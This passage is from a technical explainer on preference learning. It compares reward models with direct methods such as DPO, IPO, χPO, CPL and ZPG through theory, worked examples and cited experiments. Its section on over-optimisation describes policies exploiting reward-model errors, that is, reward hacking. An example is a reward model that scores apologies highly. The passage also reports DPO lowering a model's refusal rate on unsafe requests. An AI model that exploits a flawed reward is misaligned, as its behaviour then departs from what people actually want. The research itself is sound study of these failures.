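The theory also doesn't explain why the implicit reward did 10 points better when the subject changed from chat to maths and code. Razin and colleagues say that other factors probably affect generalisation too. They tried removing the reference policy from the implicit reward and giving the explicit reward representations from the middle of a response, but neither change accounted for the gap.

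### Do the two accounts conflict?

The papers disagree about why explicit rewards rank responses more accurately. Swamy and colleagues attribute the difference they found on held-out comparisons to the implicit reward having to learn a more complicated function. But in the Hamiltonian-cycle test, the gap between generating and verifying an answer was about as wide as it can be, and the implicit reward was slightly more accurate. The gap alone is therefore not enough to make implicit rewards inaccurate. It could still contribute in summarisation, where a reply's quality depends on more than a single clear-cut property.

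This conflict does not extend to which method produces the better policy, since Razin and colleagues accept that generation-verification gaps may explain why policies from the two-stage method outperform those from DPO. Their policy could rank cycles but not produce them, so getting cycles would require a further stage of search or training. Either reward could guide that stage, although reinforcement learning makes little progress until some of the policy's attempts succeed.

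Sensitivity to wording would also make DPO policies worse, and Razin and colleagues suggest it as another cause of the performance gap. The gap nearly disappears with two-word summaries, as the generation-verification account predicted. Sensitivity to wording does not obviously explain this, because Razin and colleagues' proof that implicit rewards fail on new words concerns even shorter responses. Comparing explicit and implicit reward accuracy on two-word summaries would help separate the two causes. If the implicit reward were still much less accurate there, sensitivity to wording would explain the accuracy gap but not the difference between the policies.

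The theorem about sparse rewards supports the view that a policy has more to learn than a reward model, because it must also learn future value. Razin and colleagues object that the theorem relies on unusual models and on an estimation method tailored to one particular reward. The summarisation experiment depends on neither, and it shows that, for models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, fitting a reward model first can produce better results from the same human comparisons, though the reason is still in dispute.

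## Does a reward keep training stable where feedback is missing?

Comparisons cover only a tiny part of what a language model could write. Training can make a response more probable even if nobody has compared it with anything, and then the data don't show whether the change was an improvement. If a reward model limits such changes, a reward function is necessary in the computational sense, because training without one would be unstable.

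### How an uncompared response can take over

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference policy gives each a probability of one third, and β is 1. The data contain only comparisons in which A beats B. The DPO loss depends only on how far the ratio of A's probability to B's has moved from its value under the reference policy, so C does not appear in the loss.

| Policy | A | B | C | DPO loss | Divergence from the reference |
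|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.693 | 0 |
| C stays the same | 0.635 | 0.032 | 0.333 | 0.049 | 0.33 |
| C takes over | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.049 | 0.54 |

A is 20 times as probable as B in both of the lower rows, so the loss is the same. But in the last row, A is less probable than it was before training, and the model produces the untested C 79% of the time.

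DPO is derived from an objective that penalizes moving away from the reference policy, but its loss measures that movement only on responses in the data. In the last row, A and B have both become less probable, and measuring them doesn't show where the probability went. The second stage of the two-stage method draws responses from the current policy and penalizes each one by $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. A policy that has drifted to C produces C most of the time and receives a penalty of 0.86 each time.

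This penalty is not enough by itself. Suppose the reward model scores A at 1.5 and B at −1.5. If it scores C at 0, the second stage reduces C's probability to 18%. But if it scores C 1.37 points above A, the policy in the last row is the best one, even after the penalty. Sampling from the policy exposes a drift towards C, but the reward model's score for C is still a guess.

### Global and local coverage

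Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, worked out how much coverage each method needs. They assume that the compared responses come from the reference policy, and they measure coverage by the largest value of

$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

A large ratio means that a policy often gives a response that the data rarely contain. Global coverage limits this ratio to κ for every possible policy, while local coverage limits it only for policies within a certain divergence of the reference policy. If the reference policy gives some response once in a million attempts, the global κ is at least a million, because one possible policy gives that response every time.

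Let ε be the average squared error of the learned reward on the reference policy's responses. The policy's score on the penalised objective then falls short of the best possible score by at most an amount of order

$$\kappa\sqrt{\varepsilon}.$$

κ is the global limit for DPO and the local limit for the two-stage method. The local limit is never larger than the global one and may be much smaller. The two-stage result assumes that the reward model's scores stay between $-R'$ and $R'$, which keeps the policy's divergence from the reference policy below $2R'/\beta$.

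A counterexample shows why local coverage is not enough for DPO. Suppose the reference policy gives A and B but never C, β = 1, and DPO's implicit rewards for A and B are both 0.01 too low. A and B then each get about 1% less probability than they should, and the missing 1% goes to C. Since the reference policy never gives C, the divergence is infinite and the penalised score is minus infinity, even though the implicit reward was almost exactly right on every response in the data. In the two-stage method, the best policy multiplies each reference probability by a finite factor, so C stays at zero. Song and colleagues prove a similar result for IPO, another direct method.

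The counterexample shows that a policy can be terrible even when its implicit reward is accurate, but it does not show that training would produce that policy. A real language model also gives every sequence of tokens some probability, so the divergence would be large but finite.

Song and colleagues acknowledge that the two-stage method would fail in the same way if the reward for C could grow without limit. They consider a limit realistic because developers routinely clip or normalise a reward model's scores, whereas a log ratio has no natural limit. They also show that DPO would have the same guarantee as the two-stage method if someone first removed every policy whose divergence exceeded $2R'/\beta$. Nobody can do this for a real network, but the result shows that the guarantee comes from limiting the divergence and does not require a separate reward model.

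Local coverage also guarantees little when β is small. If reward scores range from −1 to 1 and β is 0.1, the second stage can multiply a response's probability by as much as 485 million.

### When the preferred response becomes less probable

Real networks also move probability away from the responses people prefer. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term likelihood displacement for cases where the preference loss and the average log-probability of the preferred responses both fall. They call it benign if the probability goes to equally good responses, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

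In their simplest experiment, a model outputs a single token to indicate whether it agrees with a statement. The team first trained each model to imitate the preferred answers, then ran DPO on one prompt, repeating this with ten prompts. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" cut the probability of "Yes" from 99% to as little as 3%, but variants such as "yes" became more likely, so the displacement was benign. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" cut the probability of "No" from 85% to 1%, and "Yes" was among the tokens that rose most in probability.

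A simplified version of the network shows how this can happen. A language model scores each possible next token by multiplying its hidden representation of the text so far by that token's output weights. Suppose the representation is a single number and the weights are −2 for "Never", −1 for "No" and +1 for "Yes". DPO moves the representation in the direction of the preferred token's weight minus the rejected token's. If "No" is preferred to "Never", that is −1 − (−2) = +1. If the representation rises by 0.1, the scores of "Never", "No" and "Yes" change by −0.2, −0.1 and +0.1. The score of "No" rises relative to that of "Never", which reduces the loss, but the score of "Yes" rises relative to both.

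For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a score that predicts which comparisons cause the most displacement. If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the hidden representations over the tokens of the preferred and rejected responses, the score is

$$H_w \cdot H_l - \lVert H_w \rVert^2.$$

The score is higher when the network represents the two responses similarly. The derivation assumes that the representations can be adjusted freely, which isn't true in a real network, but the score also identified the most harmful comparisons in ordinary datasets.

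In the most serious result, the team used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on a benchmark of such requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the comparisons with high scores was enough to prevent the drop without a reward model, and it worked better than adding a term to the loss that directly raises the probability of preferred responses.

Later work proposes other causes of displacement. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that a training step on one comparison made its preferred response more probable, but that steps on many comparisons interfered with each other. Interference may well contribute, but displacement also occurs with a single prompt, so interference is not required. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that the lost probability can move to whichever responses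 were already likely under the starting policy, so the quality of that policy matters. The problem is still open. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) describes displacement as a critical issue for DPO and related methods, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) looks for conditions under which such training is both tractable and stable.

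A fall in the preferred response's probability can also be what people would want. Song and colleagues give an example in which the best response is missing from the data. They swap the example's two reward weights by mistake. With the weights corrected, the three responses have rewards of 1, 5.5 and 10, and the data compare only the first two. The reward is linear in the responses' features, so a linear model fitted to those comparisons correctly predicts 10 for the third. With β = 1 and a uniform reference policy, the third response's probability should rise from 33% to 99%. The second's should therefore fall from 33% to 1%, even though people nearly always prefer it to the first.

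They tested this in a simulation with 100 responses described by 16 features. The data covered only 50 of the responses and left out the best one. DPO and a two-stage method both made the preferred responses less probable and the best response more probable. They then removed the features, so that comparisons of some responses gave no information about others. DPO still made unseen responses more probable, but now regardless of their quality.

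### When one response always wins

DPO can also drift because people agree too much. If A wins every comparison with B, neither DPO nor a reward model has an optimum. DPO keeps pushing B's probability towards zero, and β, which should limit how far the policy moves, only affects how quickly this happens.

A reward model usually stops short of this extreme. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) summarises the argument that, in practice, learning a reward is itself an important source of restraint. A reward model trained for a limited time gives A a finite lead, and β then determines how far that lead moves the policy.

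IPO, or identity preference optimisation, restores the restraint without a reward model. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, replace the reward with the probability that a response beats one drawn from a fixed policy. This probability is at most 1, so it cannot grow without limit as a fitted reward can. If τ is the weight of the penalty, the loss for one comparison is

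$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_l)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2.$$

With τ = 1 and the uniform reference policy, the loss is zero when A is 1.65 times as probable as B. A larger ratio increases the loss, even if A wins every comparison.

But C does not appear in this loss either. The loss is almost zero when A, B and C have probabilities of 0.20, 0.12 and 0.68, even though the untested C is then the most likely response. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes the general objection that IPO limits the ratio between two responses but not the policy's distance from the reference policy. IPO stops A's lead over B from growing forever, but it adds no evidence about C.

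### A stronger penalty without a reward model

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the usual penalty is too weak for both methods. It grows with the logarithm of $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so each time the policy gives a response it has made 1,000 times as probable, the penalty is only 6.9β. They add a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which grows with the ratio itself, so it adds 1,000β for the same response.

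Their direct method, chi-squared preference optimisation or χPO, needs little more than a one-line change to DPO. Where DPO uses $\log z$, with $z = \pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, χPO uses

$$z + \log z,$$

and clips the difference between the two implicit rewards. In the example at the start of this section, the loss before clipping is 0.028 when C takes over but 0.008 when C stays at one third. The loss now depends on A's own probability as well as its ratio to B. For true rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the best policy under the usual penalty can multiply a response's probability by up to 22,000. Under the combined penalty the limit is 11.

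The guarantee compares χPO with any policy $\pi^*$ of interest. Let $\kappa(\pi^*)$ be the average of $\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ over the responses that $\pi^*$ gives, and let $|\Pi|$ be the number of policies in the class. With $n$ comparisons and a suitable β, χPO's average reward falls short of that of $\pi^*$ by at most an amount of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa(\pi^*)\,\log|\Pi|}{n}}.$$

χPO therefore does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well, even if the data cover other policies badly. The corresponding bounds for DPO depend on the worst-covered policy in the class.

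The result assumes Bradley-Terry preferences, bounded implicit rewards, and a policy class that contains the best policy under the combined penalty. The bound also grows exponentially with the range of the true rewards. The best β depends on $\kappa(\pi^*)$, which developers do not know, and a β chosen without it gives a weaker bound that grows with $\kappa(\pi^*)$ instead of its square root.

An example from Huang and colleagues shows how the extra penalty helps. The data contain 100 comparisons, and the reference policy gives a decent answer, with a reward of 0.5, half the time. Two rare answers each have a probability of 0.5%, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0. All remaining answers have a reward of 0. The chance that neither rare answer appears in the data is 13%, and the fitted reward may then be higher for the wrong one.

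At β = 0.1, DPO gives the wrong rare answer 60% of the time, and the average reward drops from 0.26 under the reference policy to 0.20. χPO gives that answer only 3% of the time and averages 0.47. A larger β helps DPO, but with the best β for each method, DPO still averages 0.42 and χPO 0.48. A two-stage method with the usual penalty and the same fitted reward would produce the same policy as DPO, so a separate reward model would not help.

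Huang and colleagues also compared the two direct methods on summaries of Reddit posts, using a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters. The table gives win rates judged by GPT-4o and averaged over three runs.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
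| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

With the standard settings in the top row, the difference was within the margin of error. χPO was much more robust when the penalty was weak or training was long, although it too got worse by the fourth pass at β = 0.05. This was a preliminary test on one small model.

### Policies that exploit errors in a reward

A reward model scores responses that nobody has compared, and its mistakes there can mislead the policy. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model labelled comparisons, a second reward model learned from the labels, and the policy maximised the second model's score. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the gold score first rose and then fell, a decline called reward over-optimisation. The shape of the curve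 depended on the optimisation method, and its coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the learned reward model.

An example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how a reward that is mostly right can do this. A model gives two ordinary responses 49% of the time each and a rare one 2% of the time. People would find them acceptable 90%, 60% and 40% of the time. The learned reward puts a weight of 0.6 on acceptability and 0.4 on an irrelevant feature. If only the rare response has this feature, the three rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64.

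The reward ranks the two common responses correctly, so a little optimisation helps. Reducing β to 0.1 raises average acceptability from 74% to 82%. At β = 0.02, the policy gives the rare response 86% of the time and acceptability falls to 47%. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports a real case of such a feature, in which a reward model had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies.

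Leaving out the reward model does not prevent the decline. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it with three direct methods, DPO, IPO and SLiC, in models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, DPO's win rate peaked about halfway through the first pass over the data. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that over-optimisation persists in two-stage training, in DPO and in methods that pick the best of several responses. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) also reports the rise and fall both with and without a reward model. It adds that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but did not identify an explicit law for its effect.

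### Is it the reward, the samples or the penalty?

In 2024, several teams reported that PPO beat DPO, and they often credited one particular difference between the methods. According to Song and colleagues' review, Tang and colleagues credited sampling from the current policy, while Xu and colleagues argued that PPO rules out bad policies that DPO allows. But PPO differs from DPO in its reward model, its samples and its penalty, so a win for PPO doesn't by itself show which of these differences mattered.

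Song and colleagues' own method, HyPO, comes closer. It trains on human comparisons with the DPO loss and measures the usual penalty on fresh responses from the current policy, which no person or reward model judges. In the three-response example, this is enough to stop the takeover. For any positive penalty weight, the best policy for the combined objective gives C between a third and a half of the time.

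On Reddit summaries, a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with HyPO had a win rate of 50.5%, compared with 44.4% for DPO, and its divergence from the reference policy was 49, compared with 69. Published win rates for PPO are still higher. Song and colleagues suggest that PPO's learned reward may generalise better, which fits Swamy and colleagues' finding that explicit rewards rank new responses more accurately.

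Fresh responses can help more if someone judges them. Once C reaches 79% in the example, about 32% of pairs drawn from the policy compare A with C. If people prefer A, direct training on those pairs lowers C's probability again. Calandriello and colleagues' online version of IPO works this way, but a trained preference model supplies the labels. That model can be wrong about unfamiliar responses, just as a reward model can. Human labels avoid this problem, but Huang and colleagues note that collecting them throughout training is often impractical.

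The evidence therefore suggests that the penalty is the main source of stability when there are no new judgements. HyPO and χPO both become more stable without a reward model, and χPO also needs no fresh samples. Huang and colleagues prove strong guarantees for a two-stage method with the chi-squared penalty, so the benefit does not depend on training the policy directly. If the penalty is not strong enough, a reward model can push the policy towards responses that the reward model wrongly scores highly.

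A penalty can keep the policy close to responses the data cover, but it doesn't show whether C is better than A. To improve on the covered responses, a method needs either new judgements or a model, such as an explicit reward model, that generalises correctly from the old ones.

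## What changes when results depend partly on chance?

DPO and the two-stage method are guaranteed to agree only if the environment involves no chance. A language model writing a single response meets this condition, but a robot whose wheels sometimes slip does not, and neither does an assistant whose next step depends on the user's reply. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* extends DPO to tasks with many steps, but only for environments where each action has a single possible result.

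### A gamble that wins most comparisons

In this example with invented numbers, a safe action always leads to an outcome worth 0, while a gamble leads to an outcome worth +1 with probability 0.8 or −6 with probability 0.2. The gamble's average value is 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4, so the safe action is better.

People see one outcome of each action and choose between them as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. They prefer a won gamble to the safe outcome 73.1% of the time and a lost gamble 0.25% of the time. Overall, the gamble wins

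$$0.8\,\sigma(1) + 0.2\,\sigma(-6) \approx 58.5\%$$

of the comparisons. A direct method that sees only the actions and the choices infers that the gamble is better by log(0.585/0.415), or about +0.345. If the reference policy takes each action half the time and β is 0.1, DPO takes the gamble 97% of the time, while the best policy under the penalised objective takes it 2% of the time. More comparisons would not help, because the gamble would still win 58.5% of them.

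An explicit reward model that scores outcomes learns the values +1 and −6. The second stage then finds the gamble's average value, −0.4, either by trying the gamble repeatedly or by using known odds.

DPO fails here because a policy chooses the action but not the outcome. The probability of gambling and winning is the policy's probability of gambling times 0.8. The reference policy faces the same odds, so the 0.8 cancels:

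$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(\text{gamble}) \times 0.8}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{gamble}) \times 0.8} = \beta \log \frac{\pi(\text{gamble})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{gamble})}.$$

The same happens with the 0.2 for a loss. The implicit reward is therefore identical for a win and a loss, and the best fit is the single number that reproduces the overall share of comparisons the gamble wins. That share barely reflects the size of the loss. If a lost gamble were worth −60, the gamble would still win 58.5% of comparisons, although its average value would be −11.2. An explicit reward model that took only the action as its input would make the same mistake, so a separate reward model helps only if its score can depend on the outcome.

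Rare losses are a problem for the reward model too. Among 1,000 comparisons of the two actions, about 200 would involve a lost gamble, and there is a 61% chance that nobody would prefer the lost gamble in any of those. In that case, lowering the value of a loss would always improve the fit, so no finite value would fit best. The decision would still be right as long as the fitted value was below −4.

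If people always chose the better outcome without error, their choices would show only how the outcomes rank. A loss worth −1 would produce the same data as a loss worth −6, but it would make the gamble the better action. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* with a similar choice, between a safe action and a gamble with equal chances of winning some amount and losing 10. The gamble is worth taking if the win is 11 but not if it is 9, and error-free comparisons of outcomes are the same in both cases.

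### Judging outcomes or judging decisions

So far, people have judged outcomes. But someone who knows the odds might prefer a safe action to a gamble even after seeing the gamble win, because gambling was a bad decision. The usual assumption, which Knox and colleagues call the partial-return model, is that people compare the total reward in two clips. In their alternative, the regret model, people compare how far each clip departs from the best possible decisions.

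Suppose the virtual dog is six steps from the yellow tile and loses 1 point per step. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the tile, and another shows it taking two steps away. Each clip has a partial return of −2, so the usual model predicts that people will choose each one half the time. The first clip has a regret of 0. The second has a regret of 4, because it leaves the dog eight steps from the tile and so the dog will need ten steps in all instead of six. The regret model predicts that people will prefer the first clip 98% of the time.

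In general, the regret of a clip is

$$\text{regret} = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big],$$

where $V^*$ and $Q^*$ are the state and action values under the best policy. Regret is thus the negative of the summed advantages. The chance of preferring a clip is a logistic function of how much lower its regret is.

Because $Q^*$ averages over everything that could follow an action, luck doesn't affect regret. The gamble has a regret of 0.4 whether it wins or loses, so people choose it 40.1% of the time. A direct method then infers the correct difference of −0.4.

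| What people judge | How often they choose the gamble | Value inferred from actions alone | Average of rewards fitted to outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | 58.5% | +0.345 | −0.4 |
| Decisions | 40.1% | −0.4 | −0.4 |

In the lower row, the reward model gives both a won and a lost gamble a score of −0.4. This score is an advantage being treated as a reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) finds this error fairly harmless if developers avoid one pitfall. In this example, the two-stage method is right whether people judge decisions or outcomes, while the direct method is right only if they judge decisions. With a mixed group, the direct method favours the gamble once more than about 54% of the answers are judgements of outcomes.

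### What judgements of regret reveal

Knox and colleagues also prove that the regret model is identifiable, meaning that unlimited comparisons of every pair of clips determine which policies are best. The proof runs as follows:

1. A clip has zero regret if every action in it is optimal, and positive regret otherwise.
2. People's choices rank all the clips by regret, so the clips at the top of the ranking are exactly the optimal ones.
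3. A reward function that fits the choices perfectly must put the same clips at the top.
4. Those clips show which actions are optimal in each state, so the fitted reward has the same best policies as the true one.

This works with or without errors in people's choices, and with or without chance in the environment. But it recovers only a reward with the same best policies as the original reward.

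The partial-return model has no such general guarantee, even when chance plays no part. Adding 2 to the dog's reward for every step doesn't change the model's predictions about clips of equal length. But the dog would then gain 1 point per step and do best by never reaching the yellow tile. If each clip contains only one step, the discount factor can't be inferred from the comparisons either.

### Which model fits people better?

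To find out how people judge, Knox and colleagues taught participants a game in which a van crosses a 10-by-10 grid to a destination worth $50 while avoiding sheep that cost $50 to hit. Participants then compared pairs of short clips. Excluding people who had misunderstood the task left 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. The regret model gave the actual choice a typical probability of about 57% (an average loss of 0.57), compared with 54% for partial return (0.62) and 50% for guessing (0.69). When the team fitted rewards to small subsets of the comparisons, the regret model also led to near-optimal policies more often than partial return did.

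However, the van always moved as directed. The experiment therefore shows that people consider where a clip leads as well as the rewards within it, but it can't show whether they disregard luck. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, separate the regret model from one based on the change in expected return:

$$\text{rewards in the clip} + V^*(\text{end}) - V^*(\text{start}).$$

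When results do not depend on chance, this measure equals the negative of regret, so the van data fit both models equally well. When chance is involved, the measure includes good and bad luck. In the gamble example it gives +1 for a win and −6 for a loss, and the direct method goes wrong again. The best human evidence for the regret model therefore does not distinguish the case where the direct method succeeds from the case where it fails.

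Developers may be able to influence which judgement people make. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried showing participants the calculated regret or partial return, training them to use one of these measures, and changing only the wording of the question. Showing the values and training participants both brought choices close to the intended model, though training did not always carry over to a new task. Rewording had significant effects only for some models and settings. Showing the calculated values is not an option in practice because it requires already knowing the reward.

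Judging a decision also takes more knowledge than judging its outcome. To judge the decision to gamble, someone who sees the gamble win has to know that it loses a fifth of the time and how bad a loss is. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that the regret model assumes people can recognise good decisions, which is less plausible when those people lack expertise.

### Contrastive Preference Learning

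If people do judge decisions, training needs no reward model, even when outcomes depend on chance. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, derive a direct method, CPL, from the regret model. They consider policies that maximise reward plus α times entropy. The best such policy satisfies

$$A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s),$$

where $A^*$ is the advantage under that policy. The equation holds in environments with chance because $A^*$, like regret, already averages over what might happen next. Putting it into the regret model gives the probability that people prefer clip $\sigma^+$ to clip $\sigma^-$:

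$$P(\sigma^+ \succ \sigma^-) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{\sigma^+}\gamma^t \alpha \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) - \sum_{\sigma^-}\gamma^t \alpha \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big).$$

CPL adjusts the policy to make the observed choices as probable as possible. In the gamble example with α = 1, it learns to gamble 40.1% of the time. The log-probability of gambling is −0.913 and that of not gambling is −0.513, so the first is 0.4 lower, as it should be.

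With no discounting, this is the same formula as the loss described at the start, which compares the probabilities a policy assigns to two trajectories. So the same loss can be right or wrong depending on what people had in mind when they chose. DPO is also a special case, where every clip has one step and both clips start from the same state.

Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL finds the best policy given unlimited comparisons and a flexible enough policy network. They assume that people measure regret against the policy that maximises reward plus entropy, and that developers know the discount factor people use. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) builds on a version that replaces the entropy term with a penalty for deviating from a reference policy.

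Tests on six simulated robot-arm tasks compared CPL with a method that first fits a reward. When each clip appeared in only one comparison, CPL did better on five of the six tasks. With camera images as input and the same kind of comparisons, the two methods did about equally well. CPL was 1.6 times as fast and used 2.1 million parameters instead of 9.6 million. But a program produced the labels by estimating regret, so the data followed CPL's assumption.

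CPL had mixed results with real human comparisons. On four datasets of simulated walking and hopping, with 100 or 500 comparisons each, it was clearly the best method on one and clearly the worst on another. The team suggests that the one person who labelled that last dataset followed fixed rules that did not match regret. Because there were few human comparisons, the team also trained a model to predict preferences between whole clips and used it to label more pairs. This version of CPL relies on a separate model of what people prefer, though it has no reward for single steps.

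### Replacing the reward with a value function

Hejna and Sadigh's Inverse Preference Learning (IPL) handles chance while keeping the assumption that people judge partial returns. It computes each reward from $Q$ by subtracting the discounted average value of the next state, so it needs no reward network. Training alternates between adjusting $Q$ so that the computed rewards predict people's choices and improving the policy with a standard reinforcement-learning update.

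To apply IPL to the gamble, suppose the agent first enters a "won" or "lost" state and collects the outcome's value on its next step. The correct $Q$ is then 1 in the "won" state, −6 in the "lost" state and −0.4 for choosing to gamble. With no discounting, the computed reward for choosing to gamble is

$$-0.4 - \big[0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times (-6)\big] = 0.$$

The rewards in a winning clip therefore add up to 1 and those in a losing clip to −6, which matches how people choose. The policy can get the correct value of gambling, −0.4, directly from $Q$.

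The average inside the brackets is essential. If a program subtracted only the value of the state that actually followed, a winning clip would total (−0.4 − 1) + 1 = −0.4, and a losing clip would total (−0.4 + 6) − 6 = −0.4. The scores would again be the same, and fitting people's choices would push them both to +0.345. IPL therefore needs a good estimate of the average value of what follows each action, which it has to learn from experience of the environment.

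Hejna and Sadigh also have to limit the size of the computed rewards, because comparisons do not fix the zero point of these rewards and $Q$ might otherwise grow forever. They prove that IPL reaches the best policy for the reward that fits the comparisons under this limit, provided that this reward is unique and the reinforcement-learning update would find the best policy for a fixed reward.

### Asking many people about the same outcomes

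Zhang and Ying (2024), in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, avoid both a reward network and a value network. Their algorithm, ZPG, improves a policy by testing small random changes to its parameters:

1. Make a changed copy of the current policy.
2. Run both policies to get $N$ pairs of trajectories.
3. Ask $M$ people to compare each pair, and record the share $p$ who prefer the changed policy's trajectory.
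4. Convert each share into a difference in return, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and average these differences over the pairs.
5. Move the policy's parameters in the direction of the change if the average is positive, or the opposite way if it is negative, by an amount proportional to the average.

The method works because the fourth step converts the votes for each pair before averaging. Suppose one policy always plays safe and the other always gambles. In 80% of the pairs, 73.1% of people prefer the gamble, which converts to +1. In the rest, 0.25% prefer it, which converts to −6. The average is −0.4. Pooling all the votes first would give 58.5%, which converts to +0.345 and wrongly favors the gamble.

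Small panels make this conversion unreliable. With 20 judges, there is a 95% chance that nobody prefers a given lost gamble, and a share of zero converts to minus infinity. ZPG therefore sets a minimum share. If the minimum were 5%, a loss would count as only −2.9, and the average would be about +0.2. The minimum must be low enough to represent the largest possible difference in return, and the panel must be large enough to measure shares that small.

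The convergence theorem assumes that developers know the exact formula linking differences in return to people's choices. It guarantees only a policy that small changes cannot noticeably improve, which may not be the best policy. The bound on the number of judgements grows with the eighth power of the number of policy parameters, so doubling the parameters multiplies the bound by at least 256.

Zhang and Ying tested ZPG on a 5-by-5 grid where each move went in the opposite direction 40% of the time. Between updates, 1,000 simulated judges compared each of 1,000 pairs of trajectories. ZPG reached an average return of 1.94, compared with 1.80 for a reward model with PPO, 1.71 for online DPO and −4.13 for ordinary DPO. The margins of error were 0.09, so the gap between ZPG and the reward model is modest. The random reversals alone cannot explain ordinary DPO's failure, because online DPO uses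 the same formula and did almost as well as the reward model. Zhang and Ying also mention that ordinary DPO was tied to a poor reference policy.

A later algorithm, *Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2025), does not require a known formula. It requires only that people are more likely to prefer the option with the higher return. The algorithm takes a majority vote on which policy is better and ignores the size of the difference. In the example, the majority would choose the gamble if people compared single outcomes. The algorithm therefore shows them batches of outcomes, assuming that they compare the averages. Batches of two reduce the gamble's share of the vote to 49.2%, just enough to reverse the majority, and batches of ten reduce it to 41.9%. Zhang and Ying acknowledge that people may be bad at averaging many outcomes in their heads.

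### Are reward values still being estimated?

IPL estimates rewards throughout training, because it computes them from $Q$ whenever it fits a comparison. ZPG estimates the difference in return between two trajectories, uses it for one update and discards it. Sign-SZPO estimates only which policy has the higher average return, although its theorem still assumes that each trajectory has a return.

CPL never estimates the value of a win or a loss. Its policy is still optimal for some reward function, such as one that gives $\alpha \log \pi(a \mid s)$ for each action. But judgements of decisions do not determine the values of the separate outcomes. If a win were worth 0 and a loss −2, the gamble would still average −0.4, and people would make the same choices.

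When people judge outcomes, by contrast, a method has to account for how much better or worse each outcome is before it averages over chance. It can do this without storing a reward function, by having people judge outcomes in batches or asking many people about each pair. However, ZPG needs new judgements for every update, whereas a stored reward model can score new outcomes without asking anyone.

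## Do long tasks need a reward to tell which steps mattered?

An AI shopping assistant buying a shirt may take dozens of steps, such as searching, opening pages, picking a size and paying, before anyone judges its work. If the customer sends the shirt back, the return shows that the attempt failed but not that the size was the mistake. Working out which decisions in a sequence caused its final result is called credit assignment. An outcome reward scores only the finished attempt, so the learner still has to work out which steps mattered. A process reward scores every step, but someone or something has to supply the scores.

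### How the signal weakens with length

Suppose a task has $H$ steps with two options at each, and only one step affects the result. The right option at that step earns 1 and the wrong one earns 0. A learner that starts by choosing at random might make every action it took more probable after a success and less probable after a failure, always by the same amount.

The decisive step then moves in the right direction after every attempt, while each of the others moves just as far in a random direction. With 10 steps, a tenth of the change goes to the step that matters. With 100 steps, it is a hundredth. Averaging over $n$ attempts shrinks the random part, whose total size relative to the useful part is

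$$\sqrt{\frac{H-1}{n}}.$$

With 100 steps, it takes 99 attempts for the useful part to become as large as the random part.

A learner that looked for a pattern would need far fewer attempts. After 15 attempts, the choice at the decisive step has matched the result every time, and there is less than a 1% chance that any of the other 99 steps has too. The outcomes therefore contain enough information to find the step quickly, and sharing the credit equally wastes most of it. But this example is favourable because the judgements contain no errors, a single step decides everything, and the learner can recognise the same step in different attempts.

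### Inferring step rewards from comparisons of whole attempts

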